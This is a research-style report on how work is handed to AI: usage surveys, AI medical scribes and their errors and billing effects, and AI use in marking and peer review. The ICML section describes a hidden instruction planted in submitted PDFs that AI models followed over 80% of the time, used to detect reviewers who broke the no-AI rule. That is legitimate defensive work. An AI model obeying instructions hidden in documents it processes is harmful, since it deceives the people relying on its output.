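Gallup found that 51% of leaders used AI several times a week by the second quarter of 2026, up from 17% in 2023. Among employees who manage nobody, the share rose from 9% to 26%. Leaders may find more uses for AI or have more freedom to try it. They also approve other people's work, so their checking habits matter more than most people's.

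There is much less evidence that the kind of work is changing. In 2025 the most common uses among employees were consolidating information (42%), generating ideas (41%) and learning new things (36%), and HR Grapevine (2025) notes that these patterns matched Gallup's first measurements in 2024. People were using AI more often, but apparently for the same purposes. This is evidence against drift, though such broad categories could hide a good deal of it. For example, Ruth's minutes and her supplier email both count as consolidating information from a meeting.

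Gallup has also changed one of its questions. Under the old wording, the share of employees who said their organisation had introduced AI rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. Gallup then added a neutral answer, so the 41% recorded in February 2026 is not comparable with the 44%. The lower figure does not mean that employers are withdrawing AI, because the share was still rising under the new wording.

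### What Claude's records show

The Anthropic Economic Index, which Demirer and colleagues used to test their chaining model, uses conversations with Claude instead of survey answers. Software sorts each conversation into one of five types. Directive use, where the person gives an instruction and takes the result, and feedback loops, where the person mainly passes results back to Claude, count as automation. Iterating on a task, validating work and learning count as augmentation.

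The index covers the chat website, Claude.ai, and the API, a connection through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude.

| Report | When Anthropic took the sample | Chat | Programs using the API | What changed in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | About half automation | 77% automation | API traffic included for the first time |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | Augmentation rose to just over half | Automation still dominant | New ratings, such as how much autonomy Claude had |
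| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Augmentation rose slightly | Automation fell sharply | Claude Code became a large share of API traffic |

The 77% that Anthropic reported in September 2025 is poor evidence of drift. Somebody has to write a program that sends customer questions to Claude, and somebody usually has to approve it, so these are often deliberate decisions. The index classifies only the exchange with Claude, not whether anyone checks the answers afterwards. Ruth's minutes would count as automation both in March, when she read them, and later, if she stopped reading them.

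The chat figures are slight evidence against a general drift towards handing over whole tasks. Anthropic found augmentation growing in its January 2026 report, and Anthropic (2026) found a further small rise in March, as more people asked Claude to validate their work or help them learn.

The rise in augmentation may partly reflect a change in who uses the chat site and for what. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, as casual users arrived with questions about sport and home repairs. Coding was moving out of chat and into more automated tools such as Claude Code. A programmer who stopped discussing code with the chatbot and let an agent write it would have delegated more, but that work would no longer appear in the chat figures. People on Claude.ai also gave Claude slightly more autonomy in February than in November, even as augmentation rose,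 so the two measures do not track the same thing.

The fall in automation among API programs needs similar caution. Anthropic's March summary describes augmentation in that traffic as up "slightly", but the body of the report describes automation as down "sharply". Claude Code splits one coding job into many small requests, and the index labels each as a separate task. As Claude Code grew, the mix of requests changed, which could move the average even if no company took work back from AI.

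People who had been using Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand it a task outright, and more likely to work through it with Claude. Anthropic found the reverse among experienced coders, who approved more actions automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may always have been different, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Still, the result counts against the view that familiarity always leads people to hand over more.

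Anthropic last updated the index's dashboard on 26 June 2026. The newest index report is harder to compare with the older ones because Anthropic now samples conversations continuously instead of for a single week, and groups chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks. In that report, Anthropic measures delegation mainly with an autonomy rating from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), which cannot extend the earlier series on automation and augmentation.

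In the new report, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. People who choose Claude Code may already want to delegate more. But if the product itself has an effect, an employer that replaces a chatbot with an agent could increase delegation across a department without anyone choosing new tasks to hand over.

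### Asking the same workers again

Makridis's analysis followed the same people over time and found that growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from newcomers. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users was making that change between surveys. A poll of different people each time would show only that frequent use had risen. This is the closest evidence in the national data of a person's use growing in small steps, but it measures only how often people use AI, and a frequent user may still read everything it produces.

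To detect drift, a survey would have to ask the same workers about the same tasks every few months: how much of each task AI does, how they check its work, and whether anyone agreed to the change. Epoch already asks the first question, but its 20% figure relies on people recalling who used to do a task. Repeated surveys would remove the need to rely on memory. If the researchers also tested some of the output for errors, the surveys would show whether people edit less because they have stopped reading or because the output has improved.

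Keeping people in such a survey is hard. Anthropic questioned 2,192 Claude users about their well-being in March 2026 and only 624 of them again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). If people who have gone off AI are less likely to reply, the rest will look increasingly keen on it. The repeat survey was still useful because Anthropic could compare each person's two answers. Users' confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, but Anthropic found no evidence of a link with changes in their use of Claude.

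Company records avoid the problem of people not replying to surveys. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, the AI agents that staff worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The researchers estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Output records cannot show how much of this work staff read, but researchers could ask them in a repeated survey.

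## Doctors' notes: from typing relief to orders and billing

Some hospitals keep both the visit note that an AI system drafted and the version that a person signed, so researchers can see what the person changed. Most offices lack such records. In a visit note, a doctor records what the patient reported, what the examination found and what should happen next.

Doctors have good reason to want rid of this work. In a 2016 study cited in LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management*, US physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on electronic records and desk work, and 27.0% in direct contact with patients. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, 75% of health care providers say that electronic records contribute to burnout.

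Doctors' notes can be tedious to write, but the next doctor relies on them, insurers pay according to them, and a court may one day read them. Whoever drafts a note therefore already has most of the information that a prescription or a bill requires, which allowed the handover to spread to orders and billing.

### How a scribe works

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. It records the conversation, AI turns the recording into a written summary, and the doctor reviews it, according to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office. At Stanford's emergency department, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors record on a phone, and within minutes the draft fills four parts of the note: history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. Doctors choose at each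 visit whether to use it. Another part of the note states that the doctor informed the patient and reviewed the text, but this sign-off doesn't show how much of the text the doctor checked.

In the assessment and plan, a doctor records what is probably wrong and what to do about it. Even the early scribes drafted this section, so they took over more than typing. The doctor still made the judgement.

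Hospitals have adopted AI scribes faster than doctors have started using them. *Administrative AI* (2026), from PHTI, a US non-profit that assesses health technology, cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI for clinical documentation. GAO reports that the share of individual clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose only from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

### Minutes and burnout

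Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported the first randomised trial of these tools in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They assigned 238 UCLA physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its rival Nabla, or carry on as before. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The comparison group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla itself saved less than half a minute. Doctors with DAX did no better than the comparison group. These averages include visits where doctors left the scribe off. They used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If the whole gain from Nabla came from the visits where doctors used it, it saved a little over a minute in each of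 them.

Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either product. DAX users reported slightly more relief from exhaustion than Nabla users, although DAX saved them no measurable time. The relief may come from not having to type and listen at once. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may answer a stress questionnaire more cheerfully.

Two smaller or later trials had similar results. At UW Health in Wisconsin, researchers gave a scribe to 66 clinicians in three randomly ordered waves, and burnout scores fell by a clinically meaningful amount, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* adds that the scribe made the job less tiring but did little for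 the clinicians' sense of fulfilment. At Duke, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had physicians try two products in turn. Both reduced burnout, and one saved more time than the other.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the largest comparison, a non-randomised study of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes and 6,770 without, at five US hospitals over more than two years. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a drop of 10%, but no less time on records after hours. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often.

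Lobentanzer (2026) notes in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* that Microsoft has advertised savings of five minutes per visit. He also cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed their documentation time had fallen, but found no overall link between that belief and the measured change. Software developers in METR's study similarly misjudged their own speed. One doctor in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, however, found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

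### Errors, and what doctors change

The doctors in the UCLA trial reported that the notes "occasionally" contained inaccuracies that mattered clinically, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild patient safety event.

Researchers who check the notes themselves find more errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models search the resulting 565 notes for errors. After two further checks by AI models, which were told to reject any finding they reasonably could, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In another case, two products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

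That percentage is not very reliable. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a hospital would supply names and dates, and the rate is 24.8% without errors in those details. It also depends on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues could put the share of faulty notes anywhere from 28% to 97% by varying the standard. But two clinicians who reviewed samples of the failures upheld 32 of 33.

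Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison, by a company that sells AI scribes, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They also cite a comparison in which blinded raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes below notes from human note-takers on every measure of quality.

Errors in AI drafts matter less if doctors catch them, and there is good evidence that many doctors edit the drafts heavily. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts from University of California clinics with the final versions. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, rewrote 52,542 and added 165,939, or about seven changes per section. Because this is an average, many sections may still have gone unedited.

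Some of the changes were matters of judgement. When clinicians rewrote sentences, they added 10,381 words or phrases of doubt or qualification and removed 6,990. The most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly". That difference can decide whether the next doctor orders another test, but the scribe had no information about which word the doctor meant unless the doctor said so aloud. Some doctors now do say such things aloud. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study that observed or interviewed 17 family doctors, found them phrasing things for the patient and the scribe at once. They also spent a fair amount of time tidying the drafts afterwards.

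These findings don't show whether doctors edit less as they get used to a scribe. Zhou and colleagues pooled notes from a health system that began using scribes in late 2023, and did not compare each doctor's first month with their twelfth. If editing did fall, comparing signed notes with the recordings would show whether that was a good sign.

Physicians' complaints are a poor measure of how often scribes make errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco sent from inside Abridge, a widely used American scribe. Of 470 physicians, 415 sent none in more than 50,000 visits. Some may have corrected errors without reporting them, and others may never have noticed any. The largest group of safety-related comments, 18.5%, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

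Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading the draft. A doctor can spot a wrong dose on the page, but will notice a missing allergy only if they remember the patient mentioning it, perhaps after seeing six other patients.

### What Abridge added

Abridge's software began by writing doctors' notes. In August 2024 Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its members, announced that it would roll the software out to 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices (Pennic, 2024). Kaiser had tested it for almost a year, and patients had to consent to being recorded, according to Healthcare Finance News. Kaiser had made a deliberate decision to hand over a defined task. Abridge soon added other functions, and the descriptions of them below come mostly from the company itself.

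| When | What Abridge added | Who decided | What the doctor still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Draft orders for medicines, later for tests, scans and referrals | Abridge and Epic, a maker of electronic records, with a few pilot hospitals | Places the order |
| January 2026 | Insurers' approval during the visit, then in development | Abridge and Availity, a data network; the insurer Highmark had begun a similar project in 2025 | Requests the treatment, and the insurer rules on it |
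| April 2026 | Answers to medical questions, and later suggested topics for the visit | Hospitals grant access, and doctors choose whether to use it | Decides on the care |
| June to August 2026 | Billing codes, and prompts about missing diagnoses | Abridge, with Kaiser as partner on one tool | Reviews the code, confirms the diagnosis |
| September 2026 | A check of inpatient bills against the recorded conversation | Hospitals that buy it for their billing staff | Nothing new, since billing staff use it |

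When AI scribes moved from recording doctors' decisions to preparing orders, their work became clinical, because orders affect what happens to the patient. In the pilot that Abridge (2025) announced, medicines that the doctor and patient had discussed appeared in the record, ready for the doctor to order. This saves the doctor from searching for each drug in a menu and may prevent a forgotten prescription. But doctors also mention drugs to rule them out, and scribes have recorded a treatment that the clinician had withdrawn. Carelessly approving a wrong order can do more harm than carelessly signing a note that contains an error.

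Abridge says doctors review what the software prepares. Its chief executive, Shiv Rao, described the process more loosely in Nebius' *The doctor's AI will see you now*: "we can hear your orders, so we can place your prescriptions".

Prior authorisation is the rule that a US insurer must approve certain treatments before it will pay for them. Doctors dislike it at least as much as notes, and LA Times Studios puts the load at 40 requests per physician a week. Abridge (2026) aims to settle the request while the patient is still in the room, by showing the doctor which details the insurer requires. In PHTI's example of how such a system might work, a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physiotherapy, and the software shows that the insurer would approve 12 at once and what a request for more would need. Patients would get an answer in minutes rather than days. But the doctor would also see the insurer's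 limit while still deciding on treatment, and a busy doctor might well settle for 12 sessions.

Of the tasks the software took on, giving advice during the visit was the furthest from clerical work. The software answers medical questions using the patient's record and sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and by June 2026 Abridge was also describing a feature that suggested topics to raise with the patient. Doctors don't sign off on the advice separately, and it shows up only in what they then say, order or write. Eric Poon, Duke's chief health information officer and a practising doctor, was enthusiastic about it in Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands AI decision support to more clinicians*, but added, "Maybe, most of the time, I don't end up using it", which suggests that he exercises judgement.

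Doctors' notes had always been partly financial documents, and the billing tools made them more so. In the United States a doctor charges for a visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. Since August 2026 Abridge has shown a suggested level below the assessment and plan, along with the evidence for it, and the doctor can change it. Abridge explains in *Now in Practice* (2026) that it shows its reasoning because "an unexamined suggestion can become an audit conversation months later". This is a sensible precaution, and by taking it Abridge acknowledges that some doctors would otherwise accept the suggested level without checking it.

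Another tool prompts hospital doctors about missing or vague diagnoses. Care Signals, which Abridge built with Kaiser, suggests conditions the patient may have, for the doctor to confirm in the room. Abridge's *Care Signals* presents this as risk adjustment, the practice of paying more for the care of sicker patients. A prompt may both help a patient whose kidney disease everyone had overlooked and raise the payment for that patient's care. In Abridge's *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems*, a Kaiser doctor says of the prompts, "It's not forcing me to do anything."

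*Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes the September tool, which does not involve the doctor. The tool uses what a patient says at the bedside as evidence for checking the bill.

Together, these additions look much like the chaining model, in which one check at the end covers several steps. The recording becomes a note, and the note supports an order, a code and a claim. If the doctor misses an invented condition in the draft note, the error can carry through to the bill without any further mistake.

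### Whether anyone decided

Someone decided on each addition, so this is not simple drift, but it is harder to tell whether anyone at the hospital considered it as a new task. In Abridge's August 2026 announcement, Matt Kull, an executive at Inova Health in Virginia, said that choosing Abridge had been "a platform decision, not a documentation purchase". He said Inova could therefore turn on advice for its whole care team "without standing up another integration or another governance review". At UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, more than 60% of Abridge users had taken up the advice tool "largely through self-discovery, with no additional training or campaign behind it".

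Those quotations come from a press release meant to make adoption look effortless, so the hospitals may have checked more carefully than the quotations suggest. If the quotations are accurate, though, the hospitals let a review of note-taking software cover medical advice as well. That review would have settled questions about privacy and security that apply to both, but it could not have settled whether the advice was any good, because the advice did not exist yet.

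The hospitals have a strong case. The scribes do bring doctors relief, though less than advertised, and doctors who hate paperwork also hate prior authorisation and order menus. If a draft order saves time and the doctor still has to place it, its arrival after the notes is no argument against it. If a hospital refuses the advice tool, its doctors may also ask a chatbot on their own phones and include patient details. Abridge makes this argument itself, and it is a good one, because the hospital has no oversight of unsanctioned use. The company also links the text of each draft to the part of the conversation it came from, which makes checking easier than with most AI output. Doctors also seem to choose when to use the scribe, which was off for most visits in the UCLA trial.

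Judging each addition on its merits is the right standard, but somebody has to do it. The trials measured note-writing, so they no more support draft prescriptions than Ruth's six months of good minutes supported her assistant's choice of supplier. Abridge says that more than half of eligible clinicians use the advice tool each month, and that questions per clinician tripled in two months. Those figures measure popularity, but to judge the tool, a hospital would need to know how often the advice was wrong and how often the doctor noticed.

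Later buyers can get notes and clinical advice in one package. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has deployed Abridge this way at more than 75 medical centres, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*. The department's handover did not widen over time, because it began at the point that Kaiser took two years to reach.

### Higher bills

Bills seem to rise when doctors use scribes, though the reason is in dispute. Researchers at UCSF analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Adopters saw 2.8% more patients a week and billed 5.8% more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from extra visits, and the rest from billing about 3% more for each one. Insurers did not reject a larger share of the claims. The physicians had volunteered. The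 lead author, A Jay Holmgren, said it was unclear whether they were delivering more care or coding the same care differently.

Other figures are larger but come from narrower samples or interested parties. Clinicians using a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 11% more work units and 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, according to DHInsights. Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics firm tied to the Blue Cross insurers, put the extra US spending at about $2.3 billion, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. The American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and says they ignore an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code properly.

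Both sides of the billing dispute could be partly right. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits at six health systems with AI scribes shifted to more expensive billing codes between 2018 and 2024, and gives fuller documentation under the existing rules as the likely cause. Doctors who typed their own notes probably left out work they could have charged for. If so, the new bills are more accurate, but patients and employers still pay more for the same visit. Good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, had not yet appeared when Axios' *Future of Health Care* covered the dispute in April 2026.

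Insurers are acting before the data are in. In October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many of the more expensive visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, DHInsights reports. That gives doctors another reason to document more, and so to use a scribe. PHTI warns that the cuts may fall hardest on small and rural practices that never bought one. A similar escalation is happening in prior authorisation, where insurers and providers both now use AI. One provider told PHTI's workshop that their review queue keeps growing because bots keep asking questions.

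A doctor who only wanted to stop typing in the evening did not choose any of this, but the hospital's finance office may have. Rao told Nebius that to sell to a large medical group he has to win over its chief financial officer, who cares about the bottom line, as well as its chief medical officer. It is easier to sell a finance office a scribe that raises revenue than one that saves half a minute a note.

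### Where regulators draw the line

Medical device rules could mark the point where clerical software becomes clinical, since device makers must answer to a regulator for safety. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, software that only turns speech into text, which a clinician can easily verify, probably falls outside the rules, but software that also summarises with generative AI probably counts as a device. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) sets the threshold later. A scribe can write up what the clinician said without being a device, but it becomes one if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not mention.

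Under the British test, nearly every ambient scribe counts as a medical device as soon as it produces a summary. Under the Australian test, Abridge would probably have become one only when it began to give advice, and the billing tools might never count as devices, however much they affect payments.

US law exempts administrative software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. Dai and colleagues call the status of scribes under FDA rules ambiguous. Abridge attaches references to its answers, which probably helps it meet the condition for advisory software. But the law requires only that doctors be able to check the advice, and a doctor in the middle of a visit may not have time to open a journal article.

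American states have focused their rules on the recording. According to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens in on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*, Louisiana requires the doctor to tell the patient aloud before recording starts, and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note. Rhode Island's rule comes closest to a duty to check, but it would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector would need the recording or transcript to compare with the signed note, and GAO notes that some scribes may not store them.

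## Marking and peer review

A student's mark or a review of a scientific paper is itself a judgement, unlike a doctor's note, which records one. Many people find marking and peer review a burden, and some give the work to AI even though they, or their institutions, say a person should do it.

### Marking

For a 2025 report on educators, Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations that people with university email addresses had with Claude about tasks such as planning a course. The conversations took place over 11 days in late May and early June, according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. Developing courses made up 57% of the conversations and assessing students 7%.

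Anthropic's software classified 48.9% of the marking conversations as automation. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher share (65.0%). In classroom teaching, which includes writing practice problems, the software classified 77.4% of conversations as augmentation.

The 48.9% needs some care. The category also covers keeping student records, and the conversations don't show whether Claude's marks ever reached the students.

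Anthropic also consulted 22 academics at Northeastern University in the US, all early users of AI, who thought marking was the task AI did worst. One had tried it and found the results "simply not good enough for me", adding that students were paying for a professor's time, not an AI's. Anthropic sees a disconnect between what educators try with AI and what they think is appropriate. But the academics and the Claude users are different groups, so the data don't show anyone handing over marking while believing that AI marks badly. The educators who mark with Claude may think it marks well.

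Neither the conversations nor the opinions measure how good the marks were, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. A university could test AI marking by having two lecturers and an AI mark the same essays without seeing one another's marks. Lecturers often disagree, so the fair test is whether the AI differs from them more than they differ from each other. Even a good result would not settle the Northeastern professor's other objection, that the students had paid partly for the professor's own attention.

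### Unpaid reviewers and a flood of papers

In peer review, independent experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that reviewers are nearly always unpaid, and that many are graduate students or others early in their careers. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, which review full papers to a fixed deadline.

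The number of papers has grown much faster than the supply of experts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. For the 2026 meeting of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026). In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions for ICLR's 2027 meeting at 60,000, about three times as many as the year before.

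If that figure is right, the flood came despite new limits. ICLR now limits each author to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, because about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Its organisers blame the growth of the field and AI, which lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" that they cannot check. AI has therefore added to the reviewing work as well as offering a way out of it, much as product managers' AI-written code made work for the engineers at the Berkeley company.

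Conferences have responded by making reviewing, once a favour, a condition of submission. ICML requires each paper to have one author nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer", and the organisers may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the duty. Some people therefore review because they want their own papers considered.

### How many reviews AI writes

Reviews are usually anonymous and reviewers rarely have to disclose that they used AI, so researchers estimate its use from the text. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, and on reviews they generated with an AI model. They then ran it on samples of later reviews from ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*.

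| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI-written | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are the best reason to believe the later ones, because they show that the detector rarely labels a person's writing as AI-generated. Its training examples of AI writing came from a single model and a single prompt, so it may well miss reviews from other models.

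A larger analysis gave a similar result. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classed 15,899 reviews for the 2026 meeting as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half of all the reviews. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector and tested it on reviews from 2022. The detector mistook none of them for fully AI-generated text and about one in 1,000 for text that AI had lightly edited.

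That test leaves out the hardest case, in which a reviewer reads the paper, writes their own review and then has AI tidy the prose. This hardly existed in 2022. Kim and her co-authors cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled these polished reviews as AI-written. Some of the reviews in Emi's 21% probably came from people who had formed their own views.

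Emi argues that many reviewers used AI for more than wording. The more AI text a review contained, the higher the score it gave the paper. If reviewers had used AI only for wording, the scores should have been the same on average. This evidence is only suggestive, because reviewers who put in little effort may be lenient with or without AI.

Surveys of reviewers give higher figures, since they count any use of AI. In 2025, 32% of physical science reviewers surveyed by IOP Publishing said they had used generative AI when reviewing, although many publishers forbid it. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers for *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) and put the share of reviewers using AI at 53%.

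### Two ways to enforce a rule

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. To find the worst reviews, ICLR ran two AI detectors on every review. When both classed a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. The area chair treated the warning as one sign of poor quality, as they would if a review were too short.

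This approach protects people who used AI to polish their English, and it targets the quality of the review, which is what people who submit papers care about. It also puts the work back on people, because area chairs had to judge the flagged reviews in a year when a security breach had already added to their load. ICLR said it would drop reviewers whose reviews area chairs repeatedly flagged as poor, but its retrospective does not include the number dropped.

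ICML tried to enforce a ban. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers surveyed past reviewers in late 2025 and found them divided. Only 74 of the 500 people asked replied, of whom about 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI and about 30% strongly preferred to use it. The organisers therefore wrote two rules. The first banned reviewers from using AI at all. The second let them use it to understand a paper and to polish their own writing, but forbade "delegation of judgement and critique", including asking AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on the no-AI rule for their paper, and did so for 29.4% of papers in the main track.

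*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the trap the organisers then set. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in any review. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but an AI model would, and in the organisers' tests most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The chance of a given pair appearing in a review by accident is less than one in ten billion. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only commenting on the hidden text.

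| What the organisers found and did | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews caught under the no-AI rule | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who submitted them | 506 |
| Reviewers caught in more than half of their reviews | 51 |
| Reciprocal reviewers whose submissions the organisers rejected | 398 |
| Papers rejected | 497, about 2% of all submissions |

The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also deleted everything the 51 reviewers had submitted and removed those reviewers from the pool. Of the 506 reviewers, 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for a live submission, so they lost no paper. An early version of the statement linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

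Other accounts exaggerate the penalty. According to argmin's critical blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, ICML rejected every paper that an offender had co-written, but the organisers' statement covers only papers for which the offender was the designated reviewer. The penalty was still harsh, because a paper usually has several authors and the offender's co-authors had their work rejected too.

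The 506 had little excuse, because the organisers assigned the no-AI rule only to people who had asked for it or said they would accept either. The trap had also been public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It caught only the most careless users, who gave the PDF to an AI model and pasted the answer into the review form, and missed anyone who rewrote the text.

Kim and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, later surveyed reviewers anonymously, and 22.5% of those under the no-AI rule admitted using AI. Authors had demanded that rule for 29.4% of main-track papers, so if workloads were similar, roughly 5,100 of the 17,310 main-track reviewers worked under it. If 22.5% of them used AI, that is about 1,150 people, more than twice as many as the trap caught. The real number could be higher or lower, because the survey had only 1,486 respondents, including area chairs,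 and people who broke the rule may have been less willing to reply.

The permissive rule did worse by one measure, with 36.5% of the reviewers who worked under it reporting at least one use that it forbade. Some of these lapses were probably minor, since even asking AI to summarise the paper was against the rule. But a reviewer who has already loaded a paper to ask what a theorem means needs only one more sentence to ask what is wrong with the paper. ICML allowed the first request and forbade the second, and some reviewers told Kim and her co-authors that they were unsure what the rule allowed. In the chaining model, a neighbouring step likewise takes little effort to add because the earlier step has already been set up. Within peer review, delegation drift is most likely here, because a reviewer can move from getting help to handing over judgement without deciding to.

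The rules also made little difference to the outcome. The organisers assigned the rule at random for a subset of papers and reviewers. Under the two rules, these papers' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and the conference accepted 27.0% and 26.5% of them. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. The two groups used AI too similarly for this to show that AI-written reviews are harmless. Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the no-AI rule and 37.0% under the permissive one. If AI raised the score of every review it wrote by a tenth of a point, this 15-percentage-point gap would raise the average by only 0.015.

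### Why people hand over what they say they should not

A careful review takes hours, and the reviewer is unpaid and usually gets no credit. If the review is careless, the authors suffer, and so may readers who trust the published paper. The reviewer, who is anonymous, is unlikely to be found out. Lecturers have much the same incentives when marking, because handing the work to AI saves them an evening and a student who gets a poor assessment may never learn how it was produced. Reviewers and lecturers can have these incentives to use AI without thinking that it judges well.

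Checking does not help much either. Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's point that judging whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper oneself. A programmer can run AI-written code, and Ruth could compare her minutes with a recording, but a reviewer has to read the paper to check an AI's verdict, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. A reviewer in a hurry will therefore either do the whole job or approve the AI's verdict without checking it.

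Selfishness is not the only reason, and it may not be the main one. ICML's reviewers blamed their breaches on workload and uncertainty about the rules. Those who used AI generally reported writing better reviews in less time. In ICML's earlier surveys, about 40% of reviewers said that losing AI's help with writing would hamper them, and some of these said they might stop reviewing. Academics are not unusual in this. Kim and her co-authors cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy.

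The critic at argmin argues that conferences caused the problem, because people naturally offload the work when nobody believes the process can handle so many papers. The critic also predicts that next year's reviewers will remove the hidden text before they upload the PDF. That is probably right, but it doesn't excuse reviewers who accepted the no-AI rule, because authors relied on the promise that no AI would read their papers.

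Reviewers also suffer from one another's shortcuts, because most of them submit papers too. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, Liu describes choosing the permissive rule and being named one of ICML's "Gold Reviewers", but still being "quietly furious about how broken the other half of the system can be".

### Feedback and the verdict

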